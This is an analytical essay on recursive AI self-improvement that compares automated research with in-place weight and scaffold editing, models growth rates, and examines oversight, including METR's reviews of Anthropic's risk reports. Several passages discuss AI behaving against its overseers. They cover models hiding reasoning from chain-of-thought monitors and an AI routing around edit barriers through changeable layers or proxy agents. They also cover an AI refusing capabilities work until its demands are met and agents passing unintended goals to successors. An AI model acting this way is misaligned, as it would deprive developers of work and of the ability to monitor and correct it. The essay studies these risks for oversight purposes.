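- If the elasticity is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1.
- If labour is a poor substitute (an elasticity below 1), explosive growth requires that ideas become easier to find, so that even a fixed human staff would make faster and faster progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

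Even the middle case requires r to be above 1.8, because labour has a weight of 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is well below that.

Whitfill and Wu's two elasticity estimates, 2.58 and about zero, lie on opposite sides of this divide. The first reflects companies' shift from labour to computing power as computing power became cheaper. The second uses the cost of one experiment near the size of the latest model, and that cost rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

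More spending data of the same kind probably won't show which of these readings is right. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI workers to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone produced nearly as much progress as doubling both, a chip shortage would not hold back automated research for long.

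### Why turns must keep getting shorter

The models so far treat improvement as continuous, like water filling a bath. Real loops turn in steps, because a system has to finish an improvement before it can use it. Ord proved that this makes a vertical asymptote much harder to reach. If Tₙ is the length of turn n and Gₙ is the gain from it, growth approaches a vertical asymptote only if both of these hold:

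T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time

G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … grows without limit

The first condition requires the length of a turn to approach zero quickly enough. If the first turn takes a year and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many turns fit into two years, so the condition is met. Turns of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also approach zero, but too slowly to meet the condition, because their total length slowly grows without limit.

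Larger gains cannot produce an asymptote if turns stay too long. If every turn takes six months, and research ability doubles in the first, quadruples in the second and grows 16-fold in the third, the average doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half. Doubling times also shrink on the way to an asymptote, but this loop turns only ten times in five years, and ten finite gains make a finite total. If turns shorten fast enough, even shrinking gains can produce an asymptote, as long as their sum has no limit.

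Training runs, tests and single answers from a model all take some minimum time, so Ord expects turns of the loop to stop getting shorter at some point. Eth and Davidson also considered AI that keeps shortening its own training runs, and did not assume it could do so forever. If each turn still raised ability by a fixed proportion, which Ord considers quite plausible, growth might go through several phases. It would start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, speed up as AI shortened the turns, settle at a much faster exponential rate once the turns could get no shorter, and level off as the room for improvement ran out.

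Progress could therefore be dangerously fast even without an asymptote. If each turn took two months and doubled the system's ability, ability would grow 64-fold in a year. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speedup, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of ordinary progress into each year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden guess that once AI research is fully automated, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

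### Gain, transmission and delay

Not every improvement that AI finds helps with the next round of research. Some fail when the company tries them at full size, and others wait for someone to review them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes these losses in a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is the recursive gain, or how strongly better research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing were lost. The transmitted fraction, χ, is the share of this gain that survives coding, testing, training and release. The last term, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of an extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

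For example, if a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 0.75 and the effect of each extra improvement fades. If better testing and faster review raise χ to 0.8, R rises to 1.2 and the effect grows, even though the AI is no more capable than before.

The delay τ is the time between an improvement and its return as better research. When research is very fast, the effect of an extra improvement can grow at a rate of at most:

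(natural logarithm of R) / τ

With R at 1.2, that effect doubles about every 3.8 turns. Doubling takes almost two years if τ is six months, and less than four days if τ is one day. Beyond a certain point, more research effort can't speed up the growth unless the delay also falls. If R is 0.75, a shorter delay only makes the effect of each improvement fade sooner.

A short generation time therefore helps a loop greatly if R is above 1, but little if R is below 1. People and new chips also contribute to total ability, so it can rise quickly in both cases, and a steep rise on a benchmark doesn't show that R has passed 1. R can fall back below 1 as the best ideas run out.

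The model is more useful for showing what to measure than for forecasting, because its half-year delay is an assumption and nobody has estimated a, χ or σ directly. In its illustrative scenarios, raising a from 0.5 to 15 cuts the time between two chosen levels of very advanced AI from 53 years to less than six months.

### Measured times and gains

A weight-editing session in Fan and colleagues' work lasts a few hours. Weco's AIDE² graded 99 rewrites of a scaffold in eight days, or about one every two hours. Companies don't routinely report how long they take to move from one model to its successor in their research, so Ord wants regulators to consider requiring them to. Training runs alone last weeks or months, so six months is a reasonable working figure for the time between models.

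These times overstate the difference between the loops because some edits don't complete a turn. A turn is complete only when the changed system makes the next change, which never happened in the eight sessions by Fan and colleagues or in AIDE²'s main run. For AIDE², a full turn means finding a better agent, making it the editor and letting it search, which takes days. Of the weight-editing systems, only SELFWRITE completed several turns, and each turn needed eight editing sessions and a new round of tests.

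| What changes | Time | Gain | Better at making the next change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, edited directly | Hours per session | At best 6.6 points in one session; 1.45 points over five SELFWRITE generations | Nobody has tested this |
| Scaffold | About two hours per proposed rewrite, days per full turn | Grade up from 0.703 to 0.778 in eight days | No clear difference from a good human-built editor |
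| Whole model | Months | Time horizon up from 4 minutes to 12 hours in two years | Yes, with help from people and extra chips |

The gains are measured in different units, and changing the unit can change the apparent shape of progress. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved steadily in Elo points, the standard rating. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A fair comparison of the loops would use one unit, such as how much sooner the changed system finds the next improvement.

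Even without such a unit, the difference is large. A rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours is 180-fold, or a doubling about every three months for two years. No published in-place loop has sustained similar growth. Much of that rise came from human researchers and larger training runs, so it can't all be credited to the loop. But METR found that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which is at least evidence that one generation of models has a large effect on the next.

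### Is in-place change the faster loop?

The best argument for in-place change is that frequent edits can each be small and still add up to fast improvement. If a laboratory doubles its research ability every six months, a system that edits itself once a day can match that pace by sustaining an average gain of 0.4% a day.

So far, the gains have not continued. SELFWRITE's fifth generation gained nothing, and AIDE² accepted no rewrite in the last part of its run. Suppose a system improves by 5% on the first day and each day's gain is half the previous day's. It gains about 10% in all, nearly all of it within a week. Further cycles add almost nothing over the rest of the six months, while the laboratory finishes its new model and doubles its ability.

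Small gains are also slow to confirm. Fan and colleagues used a 490-problem test with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so they would need roughly 6,000 problems to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from zero. Testing therefore has to take up a larger share of each turn as turns get shorter and gains get smaller. A system that skipped such tests could turn faster, but it would keep many edits that did nothing or made it worse.

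On present evidence, each loop of in-place change takes less time, but research automation has made much more progress over any period longer than a few weeks. Most of this evidence comes from small academic or start-up projects that are only months old, while the companies building new models spend billions of dollars. A well-funded attempt at in-place change might do considerably better. However, there is no sign yet that an edited system is better at editing than a good unedited one, and more money would not by itself change that.

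The two loops can also run together. After each new model, a company can let agents rewrite the model's scaffold for a few days, collect the quick gains and then wait for the next model to make more gains possible. Ord expects very short loops, such as scaffold redesign, to level off quickly if nothing else changes, because they affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. The fast loop determines how soon a company gets the most out of each model. The slow loop sets the long-run rate of growth, so a better scaffold would speed up growth for longer only if it also helped the company finish the next model sooner.

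### What could make in-place gains larger

An in-place loop would become much more powerful if a model could learn lasting new skills from a few examples while in use. Direct edits so far have mostly changed how a model uses what it already knows, such as by helping it finish its answers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that automated research might produce a method for efficient learning during deployment. The slow loop would then have enabled larger gains from the fast one, the reverse of the order that early writers on seed AI expected.

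Gains would also last longer if the system could get better at improving itself. A weight-editing model might learn to find the layer causing a fault with fewer failed tests. A scaffold might write tools that make later edits easier to check. Either would raise the value of a in the reproduction number R, which also depends on how fast the remaining improvements get harder to find.

Trials that use less compute would also help, since they allow more attempts in the same time. AIDE² gained from this by running its research agents on a small model. The technology site Noqta reports that this model matched larger ones on the project's benchmarks. But more attempts also make it more likely that a lucky result will be mistaken for progress, so the held-out tests would have to grow too.

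### What could shorten the pipeline's turns

The simplest way for a company to shorten its generation time is to continue training from the old weights. This avoids repeating the longest stage, so the next version could be ready in weeks. It also makes the process more like modifying a model in place, and each turn probably brings smaller gains, because some improvements, such as a new network design, usually require training from scratch.

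AI workers can also cut the time between training runs, but the length of the run itself still limits how fast the loop can turn. Companies could shorten the run with faster training, more chips or a smaller run. They could also overlap the stages by having an unfinished model start research on its successor while its own training continues, but they would then be relying on a model they had not fully tested.

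Better AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their main estimate partly because it is slower than software research. Better chip designs take even longer, and Ord estimates that replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades.

Research automation can also gain speed because its results can help other companies' models, which is mostly not true of direct weight editing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* argues that an industry can therefore pass the threshold for growing effects even if no single company does. Suppose two similar companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. An extra improvement at both would come back as 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times as much in the next cycle, so its effect would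 grow, although it would have faded at either company alone. How quickly it grew would depend on how long discoveries take to pass between the companies. Publication, staff moves and shared tools can shorten that time, and secrecy can lengthen it.

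## What overseers can see in each loop

Automated research leaves much more evidence than an AI that edits itself. Overseers, who may be company staff, outside evaluators or government officials, can examine the code, experiment logs, training runs and finished model, and can question the people who worked on it, though there is far too much material to read in full. A model that edits its own weights may leave only the new weights, unless someone has arranged to keep other records.

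| Trace | Automated research | In-place change |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Dated changes to training and testing code | The program that made the edit, if someone saved it |
| Tests | Results of many experiments, including failures | Scores before and after the edit |
| Computing power | Thousands of chips for weeks or months in a large training run | Often a single machine (eight chips for SELFWRITE) |
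| Written reasons | Plans, reports and chains of thought | The transcript of the editing session, if someone saved it |
| People | Staff who chose the project and followed the work | Possibly nobody |
| Result | A new model, which staff can test beside the old one | Changed weights or code, which may already be in use |

A record is useful only if overseers can understand it and act on it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by checking AI-written work for errors. The "oversight gap" is their term for the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets, and they think automation could narrow or widen it.

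### More records than reviewers

AI agents are in some ways easier to audit than people. As they work, they produce logs, chains of thought and activations (the numbers a model computes internally). A company can also monitor agents continuously, which human researchers would not accept. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes automated monitoring of how the company's staff and agents use its models, including during training and evaluations. The company also reviews proposed code changes, and reviews each model before deploying it internally.

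Automated AI research is difficult to oversee because of the volume of work. If agents write eight times as much code and people read as many lines as before, the share that people read falls to an eighth of what it was. Chan and colleagues add that researchers who stop doing the work by hand may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes, and that a company may employ fewer researchers. Automation also frees time that researchers could spend on oversight, but a company may prefer them to spend it making models more capable.

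AI can review the work too, as it already does at Anthropic, but an experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that adding more reviewers of the same kind will help much. They ran 30 agents, all built on two Claude models, on 55 programming problems. On 23 of the problems, more than half of the agents failed, so a majority vote would have been wrong 42% of the time. A single agent was wrong 36% of the time on average, though the difference could be chance. There was at least one problem that no agent solved.

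These agents were fixing bugs, not reviewing other agents' code, and their instructions differed only slightly. But if copies of a model miss the same errors when reviewing code, thirty copies will catch few more errors than one. Reviewers built on other companies' models might make more varied mistakes, though the experiment did not test that.

### What a stored edit reveals

A scaffold edit is the easiest kind of in-place change to inspect, because an engineer can compare the old and new code line by line, but someone has to save both versions. Gödel Agent, for example, replaces parts of its code in the computer's memory while it runs, so a file saved before the run does not show those changes.

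Weights are much harder to inspect. Comparing two sets of weights shows exactly which numbers changed, but almost nothing about why they changed or what the change will do. Zhang and Li therefore designed SELFWRITE, their system for repeated weight editing, to save every accepted edit in a compact, low-rank form, along with the program that built it.

To see what low-rank means, take a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, which holds 25 million weights. An edit of rank r is the product of two thin matrices:

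change in W = B × A

B has 5,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 5,000 columns, where r is the rank of the edit. SELFWRITE limits the rank to 64, so A and B together contain at most 640,000 numbers, or 10,000 for a rank-one edit. The edit may change all 25 million weights, but A and B completely determine the change.

An auditor can read the program to see which layers the model chose and what it measured before changing them. The auditor can also rerun the program in an isolated environment, confirm that it produces the same edit, and check that the edit stays within the permitted size.

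The company can also easily reverse the edit by reloading the old weights, if it kept them. Subtracting B × A from the edited weights gives nearly the same result, but small differences can remain because SELFWRITE rounds the merged weights to a 16-bit format.

An edit becomes harder to reverse once others follow it. Suppose a company discovers after four edits that the first was harmful. Restoring the original weights undoes all four. Removing only the first leaves a combination that nobody has tested, and the model chose the later three edits to suit weights that included the first.

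Even with a complete record, an edit's effects are hard to predict. For an input x to the edited layer, the output changes by exactly B × A × x, but the auditor does not know in advance which questions will produce inputs that the edit affects strongly, or how later layers will process the altered output. A direction associated with unfinished mathematics answers might also affect whether the model refuses a dangerous request. The only practical test is to run the edited model on many kinds of question. In the repair experiment by Fan and colleagues, even the model making the edits misjudged them, and its needless changes undid a large part of the repair.

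Before-and-after tests help if they report more than the overall score. A net gain of two correct answers could mean that the edit fixed two answers and broke none, or that it fixed 60 and broke 58. SELFWRITE records which problems each candidate fixed and which it broke. But all of those problems are in mathematics, so the test can't show whether the edit changed the model's behaviour elsewhere.

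### When an evaluation goes out of date

An evaluation describes one set of weights running in one scaffold. Suppose evaluators need three weeks to test a model that edits itself every night. By the time they finish, the model in use is about 20 edits away from the one they started with. If they test a saved copy, their results are accurate for that copy but may not apply to the model in use.

The edits may all be small, but limiting the size of each one does not limit their total. Because SELFWRITE's 10% cap applies to the current size of each matrix, five edits at the cap, all in the same direction, would enlarge a matrix by 61%:

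1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.61

This is the worst case, and real edits would rarely all point the same way. Test scores have the same problem. A test too imprecise to detect a loss of half a point could miss ten such losses in a row, a total fall of five points. A company can guard against this by comparing each version with the original model as well as with the version before it.

Research automation has a natural point for testing a new model, before the company decides to replace the old one with it. But faster research leaves less time for testing. AISI warned in its primer that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. Kinniment and colleagues at METR found in November that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

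### What prompts a new assessment

Companies and evaluators time their reviews in different ways. Anthropic reviews a model before its own staff and agents start using it, which matters because a model may help with research for months before it is released, if it ever is. Its periodic risk reports cover the models that exist on a set date, and its safety policy sets thresholds for what AI can do and how fast it is improving. METR has tried a fixed period instead. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise, assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March.

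Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that current safety frameworks have a gap. The frameworks require companies to test a model in a good scaffold, but they base the timing of the next assessment on training. If an agent gains new capabilities by rewriting its scaffold, the frameworks don't trigger another assessment, because nobody has retrained the model. The researchers conclude that auditors should track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model.

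The argument depends partly on their untested hypothesis that a new scaffold can extend what a fixed model can do. AIDE²'s results on programming contests give this hypothesis some support. But even if a scaffold only makes a model faster and cheaper at a dangerous task it could already do, that may be reason enough to reassess the model.

Requiring a full assessment after every scaffold edit would be unworkable for a loop like AIDE², which tested about a dozen rewrites a day. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that tracking scaffold changes will produce false alarms, because a scaffold can give an agent new options without leading to sustained improvement. A company could run a short set of tests after each accepted edit and save the full assessment for large changes in score or edits that give the agent a new kind of tool.

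SELFWRITE edits a model's weights directly, without any training step, so a rule that refers only to training would not clearly apply to it. A rule that refers to any change in the weights would apply, and it would be easy to check because a computer can reduce the weights to a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does. Comparing fingerprints shows whether a model has changed since its last assessment, but not whether the change matters.

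### Measuring how much research AI does

No single record shows how far a company has automated its research, so Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and independent groups to track together. These are the main ones:

| Metric | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| AI research evaluations | How well AI does on research tasks in tests |
| Randomised trials | How people and AI compare on research work |
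| Staff surveys | How much more productive staff think AI makes them |
| High-stakes decisions | How far the company uses AI to make important decisions |
| Researcher time | How researchers divide their working hours |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, and how well oversight caught them |
| Subversion incidents | Cases in which AI systems undermined the people or controls overseeing them |
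| Researcher headcount | How many people still do the research |
| Compute distribution | How the company divides its computing power between uses |
| Capital share | How much of the research budget goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff |
| Permission lists | What the company allows AI systems to do |

The metrics are more informative together. If a company lets AI make more of its important decisions while reviewers find more defects in AI-generated work, that is more worrying than either change alone. Comparing safety teams with other teams would show whether AI is speeding up safety work as much as capability work. Chan and colleagues suspect it may not, because safety progress is harder to measure.

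Some of these numbers are much easier to get than others. A company can list its AI systems' permissions in an afternoon, but a retrospective requires rechecking past work for what reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute and capital share, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Outsiders can begin by estimating headcount and compute from public sources.

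Most of these metrics would reveal little about a model that edits itself. Headcount, capital share and researchers' working hours could stay the same while a model changed its weights every night on a single machine. Permission lists would be more useful because they could show whether a system may change its own weights or scaffold. A company would also need new measures, such as how many edits it has accepted since the last full assessment and how much the current weights differ from the ones evaluators tested.

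### How METR checked Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best public example of outsiders checking automated research. It began with a review of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, METR (2026) found the evidence for this inadequate. The staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It asked for better surveys and for measures that would give earlier warning.

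The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July has a threshold for this kind of partial automation. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold if two things are true:

- it observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research;
- the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

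In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an unpublished version that was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more.

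The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. METR's own later estimate from benchmark scores had a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. The data were too uncertain to support a claim as firm as "not yet by a factor of 2".

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives.

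That same week, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing, stating that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

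The policy allows this because it counts expected progress. That can give earlier warning, but outsiders then have to judge a forecast based largely on private data. The size of the increase also depends on the comparison period. METR found that the pace was roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that fastest rate was 1.2 times METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure would be only a 1.67-fold increase by the policy's. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it is.

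### What the evaluators could see

METR could investigate in such detail because automated research at Anthropic still produces ordinary company records. According to Mowshowitz, these included measurements from different stages of training, the compute used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR also learned when most employees got access to models, which shows how early an unreleased model could have begun to affect the company's research. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

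Interviews revealed things that the records could not easily show. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more ideas. A log of experiments would show the increase but not the ideas that researchers had skipped. Staff also disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI, so the interviews did not settle that question.

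This access seems to have changed what people knew about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for the pace of research several analysts use, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. An expert working mostly from public evidence may therefore have missed most of the change, although Mowshowitz thought anyone paying attention could have seen it.

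The terms of access matter as much as the records. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but did neither. For the November work, METR saw much more and had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had removed something important. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

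The process was also slow compared with the changes overseers may need to follow. METR published its review 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models it covered. At the rate of AIDE²'s main run, a self-editing agent could test about 1,400 rewrites of its scaffold in that time. Anyone investigating such an agent in a similar way would have to rely almost entirely on automatic records, since there might be no staff who had followed the edits and could explain them.

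### Reasoning that models do not write down

Overseers of both loops also rely on the chain of thought. If an agent writes there that it is choosing an experiment because the result will be easy to pass off as a success, a monitor can catch the problem before the experiment runs, even if the code looks normal.

However, a model's chain of thought might not include every step it used to solve a problem, or might leave out its real reasons. Chan and colleagues warn that if models try to hide misbehaviour, it could be hard to judge whether they are getting safer.

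In research automation, such a problem could grow from one model to the next. AISI notes that each generation has more influence on the next as AI takes over more of the work. If a successor did more of the research but wrote down less of its reasoning than the model before it, overseers would have less evidence of why the agents made their choices, though they would still have the code, the experiment results and the new model.

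Rewriting a scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, but it can affect which records survive, because the scaffold's code controls what the agent writes down and passes on to later steps. A company that lets an agent edit its scaffold could keep the logging code outside the part the agent can change.

A model that edits its own weights might explain its choices less from the start. The transcript of the editing session is often the only record of why it chose one layer over another, and there may be no colleague to ask. The edit could also change how the model reasons afterwards. The most successful edit by Fan and colleagues helped the model finish its answers within the token limit, but a test that measures only accuracy can't show whether the reasoning in those answers became more or less informative. Testing how informative the reasoning is before and after each edit would show whether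 a model was becoming harder to monitor as it improved.

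## Which classic arguments carry over to each loop

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion applies to either loop, while the seed AI argument is much weaker when nobody can read an AI's weights. Several other arguments that predate language models concern whether better AI will keep leading to better AI, whether an AI would want to improve itself, whether its goals would survive the changes, and whether one project could get far ahead of the others. Most don't require an AI to edit itself, so they also apply to automated research, though sometimes with a different conclusion.

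### Extendible methods

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) divides the path to superintelligence into steps. "AI" is a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" is more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether people made the AI with an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Neither is copying a brain in software, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Chalmers argued that if AI comes from an extendible method, AI+ should follow fairly soon unless a disaster, a lack of will or active prevention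 stops it.

The conclusion follows almost by definition, so the argument depends on whether AI comes from an extendible method. In 2010 that was a guess, and Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The guess has held up well, since larger and better training runs have produced a long series of more capable models. Automated research extends the same method, with AI systems doing the work.

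A model that edits its weights directly is using a different method from the one that produced it, so the success of training doesn't show that direct editing is extendible. Gains from direct editing have faded quickly so far, though better tools could change that.

The step from AI+ to AI++ needs the proportionality thesis, the assumption missing from Good's argument. Chalmers pointed out that it needn't hold for ever. If superintelligence requires ability to grow F-fold, and each generation multiplies ability by δ, the number of generations needed is:

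n = log F / log δ

A 100-fold increase takes seven doublings or 49 gains of 10%. If each generation of models took six months and doubled performance, seven generations would get there in three and a half years. Daily self-edits would get there in seven weeks, but only if each edit made the system 10% better at making the next one, and no experiment has shown anything like that.

Chalmers also showed that the argument needs only one ability that amplifies itself, not a single quantity called intelligence. An ability amplifies itself if a system with more of it can create a system with proportionately more again. Programming might be such an ability. Other abilities, such as doing science or waging war, would then grow only if they increased with programming ability, or if good programmers could build systems that had them.

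Automated research can meet this condition more easily, because companies train each new model for many kinds of work. A system that edits itself to raise one score may improve at little else. This happened with a scaffold that Xia and colleagues evolved on legal tasks without their special limits.

### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. People might decide against one, or AI+ systems might see that creating successors was not in their interests.

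*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that an advanced AI would normally want to improve itself. It called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A better algorithm is worth more to the robot than a good move because it helps in every future game. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, so a system that considers the long-term effects of its actions should value changes to its own software very highly.

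Omohundro doubted that barriers would stop an AI from improving itself. If designers prevented it from changing its own code, it might write a changeable layer on top of the fixed one, or build "proxy agents" to run the computations it could not run itself. The changeable layer is much like a scaffold around a fixed model, and a proxy agent is close to a successor. If he was right, a rule that blocked only one loop would lead such an AI to use the other.

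Neither loop today needs the drive to self-improve that Omohundro described. Fan and colleagues told their model to improve its weights, and Anthropic's engineers tell Claude which training jobs to repair. The companies and researchers supply the motive, and an agent with no interest in its own future could do the same work. We therefore don't need Omohundro's argument to predict that either loop will run, but it is relevant to whether an AI would start improving itself without instructions, or continue after people told it to stop.

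An agent without a long-term goal may still find self-improvement useful if its task is long enough. Suppose it can spend three hours building a tool that makes the rest of its work 20% faster. Building the tool would lengthen a 10-hour task to 11.3 hours but shorten a 100-hour task to 86.3 hours. As companies give research agents longer assignments, changing their own tools will more often save them time.

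Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI may have good reason not to improve itself, because a more capable version with different goals could threaten the original AI, much as it could threaten people. Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which three abilities appear: improving itself, recognising the risk from a misaligned AI, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. An AI that can improve itself but can't recognise the risk may go ahead, while one that recognises the risk but can't yet align the improved version has reason to wait. Salib considers the safer orders much more likely.

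This argument fits current models poorly. They can already describe the risk, yet they help to build their successors when asked. Salib, like Omohundro, assumes an AI with lasting goals that it wants to protect. If a model mainly follows instructions, neither a drive to improve itself nor a reluctance to do so will have much effect on its work.

A future model might still refuse. In the discussion of *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, one participant describes an AI that won't work on capabilities until its developers meet its demands. Another suggests that an AI might help anyway, reasoning as racing companies do that someone else's AI will do the work if it refuses. A refusal would hurt an automated laboratory more than a small self-editing project, because the laboratory depends on thousands of AI workers. But the company could retrain or replace the model. Chalmers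 noted that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating successors might be enough to start an explosion, unless other AI+ systems already existed and stopped it.

### Keeping the same goals

Omohundro expected an AI to protect its goals as eagerly as it improved its abilities. If an agent that loves books accidentally turned itself into one that burns them, it would spend the rest of its existence working against its original goal. He therefore thought an AI would study itself carefully before making changes, and would write out its goals as an explicit utility function. He allowed a few exceptions, such as an agent that might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and reveal that desire to discourage attacks.

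What a language model tries to do depends on its weights and its prompt, and its goals are not stored separately where they could be protected from edits. Changing the weights to improve its mathematics could therefore also change its aims. Editing the scaffold leaves the weights alone but can still change the model's aims, because the scaffold supplies the prompt, though overseers can at least read the new prompt.

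In automated research, a successor gets its goals mainly from its training data and scoring rules. AI workers help write both, so they influence the successor's goals without simply copying their own. Chalmers similarly argued that people who value scientific progress will tend to build AI that values it, and that this AI will tend to build further AI that values it too. How reliably values pass along this chain depends on each designer's ability to give the next system the values it intends.

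*Successor alignment*, by Elifland and niplav, defines its title term as the problem an AI must solve to build more capable successors that share its goals. Solving this problem would not necessarily help people, because a research agent that had acquired a goal its makers did not intend could then reliably pass that goal on. The company needs the successor to have the goals that people chose, even if the agent's goals are different.

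### The Löbian obstacle

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses "tiling" to describe an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied whether such an agent could prove that all the later versions would be safe. They ran into a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose agent A takes an action only after proving from its axioms that the action is safe. It wants to build B, which thinks faster but uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. A can't foresee everything B will do, so it can't check B's actions one at a time. It would like to reason as follows:

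1. B acts only when it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever these axioms prove is true.
3. So everything B does will be safe.

The problem is the second line. Löb proved in 1955 that a formal system of this kind can prove "if this system can prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. Suppose P is "1 = 2". A system that could prove the second line for every statement could prove it for this one, and by Löb's theorem could then prove that 1 equals 2. A consistent system therefore can't prove that all its own proofs are sound.

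A can still approve B if B uses weaker axioms that A can prove sound from its own. But B must then give its own successor even weaker axioms, so reasoning power falls with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions, though these had drawbacks.

The obstacle is the same whether A rewrites itself or builds B as a separate agent. It arises because A requires a general proof, so it is a problem for designs like the Gödel machine. Today's systems rely on tests instead, which avoid the logical problem but are sometimes wrong. The obstacle would return if a developer wanted a mathematical guarantee that an AI would stay safe through any number of later versions.

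### Trusting an edit and trusting a new model

A model with a small edit seems easier to trust than one trained from scratch. The edited model shares nearly all its weights with the original, so the AI can give both the same questions and look closely at the few answers that differ. A new model may differ from the original almost anywhere, so its tests have to cover much more.

But many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose each edit has a 99.9% chance of leaving the AI's goals intact, while each new model has only a 90% chance of sharing its predecessor's goals. If the risks are independent:

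after 1,000 edits: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

after 10 new models: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The probabilities are invented, but they show that an AI can't tell whether a loop is safe from the safety of one turn. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect, since noise in a few rows of one matrix disabled a copy of Fan and colleagues' largest model.

Some readers suggested to Salib that an AI would face less danger from editing itself, since it would not be creating a rival. Salib replied that the danger is the same, because if an edit changed the AI's goals, the new version would want to keep the new ones. He doubts the AI could stop just before its goals shifted unless it had solved interpretability and could monitor the relevant parameters.

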